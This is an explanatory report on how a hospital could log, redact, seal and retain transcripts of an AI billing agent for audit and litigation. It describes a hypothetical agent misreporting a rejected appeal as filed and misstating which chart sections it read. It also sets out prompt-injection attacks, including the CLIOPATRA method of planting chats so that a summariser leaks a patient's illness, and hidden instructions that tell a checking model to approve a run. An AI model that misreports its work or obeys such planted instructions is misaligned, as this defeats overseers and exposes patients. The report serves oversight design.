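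OpenAI offers a free redaction model small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 98% of identifying text on its main benchmark but 79.5% on synthetic medical and legal questions. Training it on a tenth of the second dataset's training examples raised that figure to 96%. The model relies heavily on context. It caught 92% of phone numbers after a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% when the number stood alone. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity.

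In separate tests, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) found that the same model caught 82% of personal details in synthetic medical text. Only about a third of the passages it flagged exactly matched the answer key, and it had more trouble with names and addresses than with emails and phone numbers. On Greek clinical text, the system in *Morpheus* (2026) removed 93.4% of quasi-identifiers, details that may identify someone when combined.

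People disagree about what is sensitive, so better software won't settle every case. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the details that always need removing, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. The best AI systems averaged 0.71 out of 1 across all 200 documents.

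Redaction can also damage a transcript that investigators want to rerun. *SlotGuard* (2026) points out that an agent may mistake a placeholder for a missing value, or copy it into a command that then fails. A replacement has to keep the form of the original, so a file path, for example, has to be replaced with another path that has the right ending.

The outline of an agent's run survives redaction better. In *RedAct* (2026), redacted transcripts kept between 91% and 97% of final answers, tool names and similar audit evidence, but also 29% of the material the researchers wanted to hide. That material was the agent's know-how, so the results may differ for patients' details. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method of working out which agent wrote which passage, and replacing personal details with placeholders barely affected the method's accuracy. A redacted log may therefore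 be enough to show who did what, but the hospital should still treat it as confidential.

### Sealed stores and separate reviewers

When an investigation needs the original text, the hospital can take it from a sealed store. This is a separate, encrypted and time-limited store of transcripts that opens only under set conditions, such as two people agreeing to open it. To require both people, the hospital encrypts a run's transcript with a key k, generates a random string a as long as the key, and computes b = k XOR a, which combines the two bit by bit. The compliance officer receives a and the privacy officer receives b. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but together they restore it.

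If one officer loses a string, the transcript becomes unreadable, which could be disastrous during a legal hold. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, can divide a key among three people so that any two can restore it. The hospital should use a different key for each run, because anyone who sees a restored key could keep a copy. It should also log each time someone opens the store. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording each export of evidence as a new entry in the audit trail.

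Two-party access protects against a curious employee or a stolen password, but it does little against a court, because a judge can order the hospital to have both officers open the store. An outside auditor could hold one of the strings, but if the auditor's contract lets the hospital demand access, a court may decide that the hospital still controls the transcript.

Lawyers who are not working on the dispute can remove privileged passages from a transcript before investigators see it. American prosecutors use "filter teams" in this way for seized files, though courts have sometimes objected. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped a government filter team from reviewing emails seized from a Baltimore law firm. The court reasoned in part that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job. The hospital would be in a stronger legal position if it chose outside lawyers to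 review its own transcripts, though the insurer could still challenge their decisions.

Labels showing what the agent had read at each point would speed up the review. In the billing run, the lawyers' memo first appears in entry 5. The reviewers could quickly clear entries 1 to 4 for privilege, unless the agent had carried over a note about legal advice from an earlier run. They would have to read the later entries in full, because the model may have paraphrased the memo in any of them.

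### Checking transcripts before deletion

The hospital could also have software inspect each transcript and then delete it. The software might check that a specialist approved the version the agent filed, that the email went to the right insurer, and that the attached pages related to the claim. The permanent log would record each rule, the version of the checking software and the result. The hospital would keep any transcript that failed a check or was under a legal hold.

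A "pass" in the log shows only that a particular program found no violation. The first two checks compare structured fields, so they can be reliable. Deciding whether a page of a chart is relevant takes judgement, and AI models make mistakes, as the auditing model in *AgentPrivArena* did. An outsider could also hide instructions in an email telling the checking model to approve the run, and the agent could relay them.

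The hospital could estimate how often its checks fail by putting a random sample of passed transcripts in the sealed store for people to review. If reviewers find no violations in 300 transcripts, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed runs contain a violation they would recognise. A sample of this size is too small to detect rare, serious violations reliably. If one run in 10,000 involved a serious violation, the sample would include no such runs 97% of the time.

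Deleting transcripts also prevents the hospital from going back to them with a new question, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts for break-ins. Checking transcripts before deleting them therefore suits routine work with well-understood risks, such as billing, better than it suits a new agent with broad access to other people's systems.

### Studying many transcripts at once

Some oversight questions are about patterns, such as how often the billing agent opens a whole chart. Anthropic built Clio to answer such questions about people's chats with Claude. *Clio* (2024) describes how a model extracts general attributes from each chat, such as its topic and language. The system then groups similar chats and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. It also prompts models to leave out identifying details, drops small groups and has another model check its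 summaries for private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that gets around these protections. Suppose the system drops groups of fewer than 50 chats. An attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom submits 49 chats that mention those details and contain hidden instructions. If the system groups them with the target's chat, the group reaches 50 and the system keeps it. The hidden instructions then tell the summarising model to include the target's illness in its summary.

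In tests on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats, the attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of target chats, and its answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when Clio analysed many chats.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company announced a pilot in which outside researchers used the system to study Claude conversations, and it published some of the resulting summaries. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that researchers or their acquaintances could plant chats. They have shown that a minimum group size does not guarantee privacy, though not that the attack works on Anthropic's live system.

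*Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in one conversation, and let M be the program that produces the summary. For any set S of possible summaries, the program must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the likelihood of any summary, so the summary reveals little about that conversation. The guarantee covers single conversations, so it protects a person who appears in many of them much less. If the hospital applied the method to its agent and one patient featured in 20 runs, the factor limiting the change in likelihood would grow from e^ε to e^(20ε) for that patient. The summaries are also less useful than ones made without the guarantee.

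Both approaches hide rare events by design. The hospital could learn from them that its agent often opens whole charts, but it might never learn about the one email that went to the wrong insurer.

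## The smallest record that still supports accountability

A short record of each action would let the hospital find the email that went to the wrong insurer, which summaries of many runs can hide. It is difficult to decide how little that record can contain. Nian and colleagues answer the complaint that audits are too invasive by proposing selective recording, redaction and encryption, but they concede that they have not established which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. The billing agent is a simple enough case to work through in full.

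### Twelve fields

Suppose the software that carries out the agent's tool calls writes one record for each request, tool call, memory note and approval, and one for the agent's final report. This reduces the transcript's thirteen entries to eight records. The standing instructions appear only as a version number, and the agent's written reasoning goes only into the sealed store. The table shows the record of the filing.

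| Field | Record of the filing | Question it helps answer | Legal duty it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Billing agent 4.2, instructions version 17 | Which system acted, and under which instructions? | HIPAA's unique ID for each user |
| Person or office that authorised the task | Specialist 0381; task: appeal a refused claim | On whose authority, and for what purpose? | Minimum necessary and purpose limitation |
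| Time | 1 September 2026, 14:32 | When? | De-identification, because HIPAA counts the date as an identifier |
| Tool, action and destination | Appeal filed through Insurer A's portal | What did the agent do? | HIPAA's accounting of disclosures |
| Object reference | Patient 7Q4, claim M82, draft 2 | With which data? | Minimum necessary and data minimisation |
| Rule and decision | "Filings need approval", version 3: allowed | Did the agent comply? | None directly, but prosecutors may ask for it |
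| Human approval | Specialist 0381, draft 2, 14:31 | Who agreed? | The GDPR's limits on automated decisions |
| Outcome | Portal accepted the file | Did the action succeed? | Breach notification, if the file went astray |
| Legal-matter flag | On since the document search | Must a lawyer review the content first? | Privilege and work product |
| Commitment | A 32-byte value | Has anyone changed the content? | Preservation of evidence |
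| Sealed-store pointer | Run 5512, expires 1 October 2026 | Where is the content, and for how long? | Storage limitation and legal holds |
| Gap entry | None | Is the record complete? | Rule 37(e) on lost evidence |

The top two rows are of little use if the agent logs in with the specialist's password, because investigators cannot tell which of them acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, told the US standards agency NIST that an agent using a person's credentials looks the same as that person in every audit log. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. If the billing agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent, the second row has to list the whole chain.

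The patient and claim references are random codes that change with every run, so a reader of the log can't follow one patient from appeal to appeal. The codes stay the same within a run so that an auditor can see whether the agent switched patients. The hospital keeps the table that links codes to patients in a separate system, but the records are still PHI.

Every field in the record takes a code, a number or a fixed phrase, because a free-text field would soon contain symptoms and legal advice. The software also has to leave out access keys, which NIST says are often stored unprotected in logs.

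The agent supplies only one value, a status code in its final report, such as "filed" or "not filed". *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* offers a principle for deciding who records the others, which is that a party should record a fact only if it could not falsify that fact undetected. In the paper's system, only the outside service may record which definition of the action applied, because a false entry would mislead every later auditor and nothing in the log would expose it. At the hospital, the software that handles tool calls would take the outcome from the portal's reply, and the approval system would record the approval.

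The legal-matter flag turns on when the agent opens a file that the lawyers have labelled, and it stays on for the rest of the run because any later text may paraphrase the file. An unlabelled memo would not trigger it. The flag's date also reveals that the hospital had legal advice by then, as a privilege log usually would. The insurer could cite a flag dated 1 September to argue that the duty to preserve evidence had already begun.

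Nian and colleagues point out that a log may not distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved. The hospital's software could number its records and add an entry marking the gap when it restarts after a failure. It could also compare its totals with those of other systems. If the chart system shows fourteen charts opened under the agent's ID and the agent's records show thirteen, one record is missing.

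### Three failures

Suppose the hospital keeps these records for six years and deletes sealed transcripts after 30 days.

The patient changed insurers in August, after the scan. The agent took the new insurer's name from the chart and sent the appeal there, although the old insurer had refused the claim. The records alone show where the appeal went, which patient it concerned and who approved it, so the hospital can work out whom to notify and ask the new insurer to destroy the file. They also show that the software checked only for approval. Nobody had written a rule to compare the destination with the insurer on the claim, and that omission is the hospital's fault. The approval does not prove that the specialist read the draft. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for permission too often.

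Someone has to open the sealed transcript to learn why the agent chose the new insurer. The mistake might well surface after 1 October, because the old insurer would never reply. By then the agent's reasoning is gone. The hospital can still find out what the appeal disclosed from the copy in its billing file or from the insurer that received it. If the two copies differ, the commitment shows which is genuine, provided the hospital has kept the salt. It should therefore keep the salts for messages it has sent for as long as it keeps the records themselves, and destroy the other salts with the transcript. But anyone who obtained both the log and the kept salts could test guesses about what a short, standardised letter said.

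Suppose two patients share a name, and the agent opens the wrong chart before it finds the right one. The records show a second patient code in a run that concerned only one patient. They also show when the agent opened the wrong chart and which sections it opened. Software could flag the mismatch within seconds. But the records cannot show whether anything from the wrong chart reached the email, the appeal or the agent's memory.

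HIPAA's definition of a breach excludes some accidental, good-faith access inside an organisation if the information goes no further, although the exception was written for people and its application to agents is untested. To rely on it, the hospital has to read what the agent wrote after opening the chart. Once the transcript has expired, the hospital can check the letters on file and the memory store, but perhaps not the search terms the agent sent to outside tools. If that isn't enough to rebut HIPAA's presumption of a breach, the hospital may have to send an alarming breach notice to a patient whose details were never disclosed outside it.

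The agent can also misreport what it did. Suppose the insurer's portal rejects the appeal because an attachment is too large, but the agent tells the specialist that the appeal was filed. The record would show "rejected" in the outcome field and "filed" as the agent's status code, so a reviewer could tell that the report was false without opening the transcript. An automatic comparison of the two entries would catch the error the same day, in time to file again.

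To find out whether the agent misread the portal's message or ignored it, the hospital needs the message and the reasoning that followed. Even those may not settle the question, since a model's written reasoning can be unreliable. After the transcript expires, the hospital can only run several tests with a simulated rejection and see how often the agent reports success, and only if the provider still offers the same model.

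The status code would catch only the kinds of false statements its designers had listed. If the agent filed the appeal properly but falsely told the specialist that it had read only the notes on the patient's spine, the code would still match the outcome. The list of chart sections would contradict the agent's statement, but that statement would exist only in the sealed store and on the specialist's screen.

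### Retention by risk

The 30-day limit is too short for appeals. Many US health plans have up to 60 days to decide an appeal over care already received, so the hospital would often delete the transcript before learning that anything had gone wrong. The hospital should set the expiry date according to when mistakes usually come to light and how much harm they can do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that the amount of information collected about an agent should probably rise with the risk of its activity. The periods below are one way to apply that idea, though no US law prescribes them.

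| The agent's work | How long to keep the transcript | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up claims or booking appointments | Delete after automatic checks, except for a random sample | Mistakes are cheap to fix, and other systems hold the results |
| Filing routine appeals | 30 days after the insurer's decision | Most mistakes surface when the insurer replies |
| Making payments or changing patients' records | Until the next yearly audit | Errors may show up only when someone reconciles the accounts |
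| Influencing treatment or refusing care | At least a year | The harm can be serious and slow to appear |
| Any work by a new agent, or by one that can act freely in outside systems | A year | Anthropic's staff took about seven months to find a break-in |

If two rows apply, the hospital should use the longer period. The software can postpone the expiry date during a run if the agent starts using a riskier tool.

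Some events should stop deletion automatically:

- a complaint, a subpoena, an investigation or any other sign of a dispute;
- a mismatch between fields, such as a second patient code or a false status code;
- a gap entry;
- a blocked action followed by another attempt at the same thing;
- the discovery of hidden instructions in something the agent read.

For the more serious events, the hospital could borrow definitions from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they affect an outsider. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly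 capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

A hospital that relied on this definition alone would miss actions that an attacker induces through hidden instructions. Under the guidance, these actions count as instructed, so they aren't control incidents. The hospital would want those transcripts at least as much as the others, so the list above includes hidden instructions separately.

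Each event should at first pause deletion of all transcripts from the same version of the agent, because a fault in one run has probably affected others. Staff could then lift the pause for unrelated transcripts within, say, two weeks, with a lawyer's agreement if a dispute is likely. Otherwise, frequent alarms would make a temporary store permanent.

### Published proposals

In early work on what outsiders need to know about agents in use, Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure: identifiers that accompany an agent's outputs, monitoring while it works (which need not involve storing anything), and logs of its activity. An identifier could come with an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, permissions, test results, developers and user. The hospital's version number partly serves this purpose by linking each record to a single description of the system, so the details don't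 have to be repeated.

Chan and colleagues would log more than the twelve fields. Their logs could cover reasoning and memory, and might have to outlast the agent by a long time because some harms emerge slowly. They give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff, whose bias might become apparent only when someone compares many companies. To protect privacy, they would give each reader only the detail and records that the reader's legitimate purpose requires. A regulator might get only totals, while an investigator who needed identifiable records might have to show a compelling reason or get approval from an independent adjudicator. The sealed store could limit access in the same way. Chan and colleagues offered their measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

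NIST is working on the identity fields. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project to link each agent to specific users and its actions to its own identity, and to track where its prompts and data came from. The paper is a February draft that consists mostly of questions. It covers agents inside an organisation and leaves unknown agents from outside for later. A blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST does not appear to have published its planned practice guide by early December.

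One of the draft's questions is how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a form that nobody can secretly alter. The hospital's record includes the purpose the specialist chose but has no field for the agent's intent. Such a field could only come from the agent's own account, and the inquiry into Mythos 5 showed how self-serving that can be. The draft focuses on security and has no equivalent of the legal-matter flag or the expiry date, which matter mainly for litigation and privacy.

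Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of authority, operation, target, arguments, scope, time, and the origin of the information behind it. The hospital's record covers most of these, but replaces the arguments with a commitment. Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. The record helps the specialist do that because it separates her actions from the agent's, but a patient who wants to challenge how the agent presented her case would need the letter. The Singapore companion report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists traceable identity as one of its ten principles for agents, separately from auditability.

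### Objections to a minimal record

When fields are chosen in advance, reviewers can use them to answer only the questions that someone anticipated. If the agent wrote weaker appeals for patients who need an interpreter, every record would still look normal, because no field records a patient's language or the strength of an argument. This is an example of the missing-field problem that Nian and colleagues described. They also limit their framework to rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

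The hospital could reply that the appeals remain in its billing files and that it can keep a random sample of transcripts for longer. But a sample would probably miss a rare fault, so the objection stands. It is strongest for agents whose failures nobody has had time to study, so the retention table sets a one-year period for all their transcripts.

The hospital also chooses which fields the log contains, even though the log may later embarrass it. If it left out the field listing the chart sections that the agent opened, an auditor could not use the log to show that the agent had read too much. Full transcripts have a similar weakness, because the hospital chooses the software that records them, but a section missing from a transcript is easier to notice than a field that was never in the log. The hospital could reassure outsiders by sending its list of fields to an auditor before the agent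 starts work, and by logging every later change to the list.

Cryptography may eventually help with false entries. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes, but does not implement, a possible proof that the values in a record follow correctly from the hidden originals, without revealing the originals. The proof would not help with a field that the hospital had left out, so the objection stands until a regulator, a contract or a standard sets a minimum list of fields. Neither HIPAA nor the Justice Department's memo does so.

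Records about agents are also records about people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. She asks what identifying agents implies for the people they act for. Chan and colleagues had warned that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about that person. The hospital's records would trace each specialist's work for six years. Replacing staff IDs with codes would reduce this privacy problem but not remove it, because the record has to lead back to a responsible person.

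The hospital's lawyers might object to this plan because it keeps for six years the part of the log that privilege is least likely to protect. Privilege covers communications, not the facts of what the agent did. An opponent in a lawsuit could also search coded fields much faster than prose, for example to find every draft that a specialist approved within five seconds.

But that is a poor reason not to keep the records. The insurer could learn many of the same facts from its own portal, the chart system's log or the specialist's testimony, and outsiders can't hold the hospital to account without the records. The records could also reduce what the hospital has to hand over. If they show that only forty runs concern the disputed claims, a judge has less reason to order the hospital to produce two years of transcripts.

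A court can still order the hospital to open the sealed store. Encryption does not make a transcript privileged, and the insurer could use the pointers in the log to request exactly the runs it wants. Sealing limits who reads the content from day to day, and the expiry date limits how much is left when a dispute begins.
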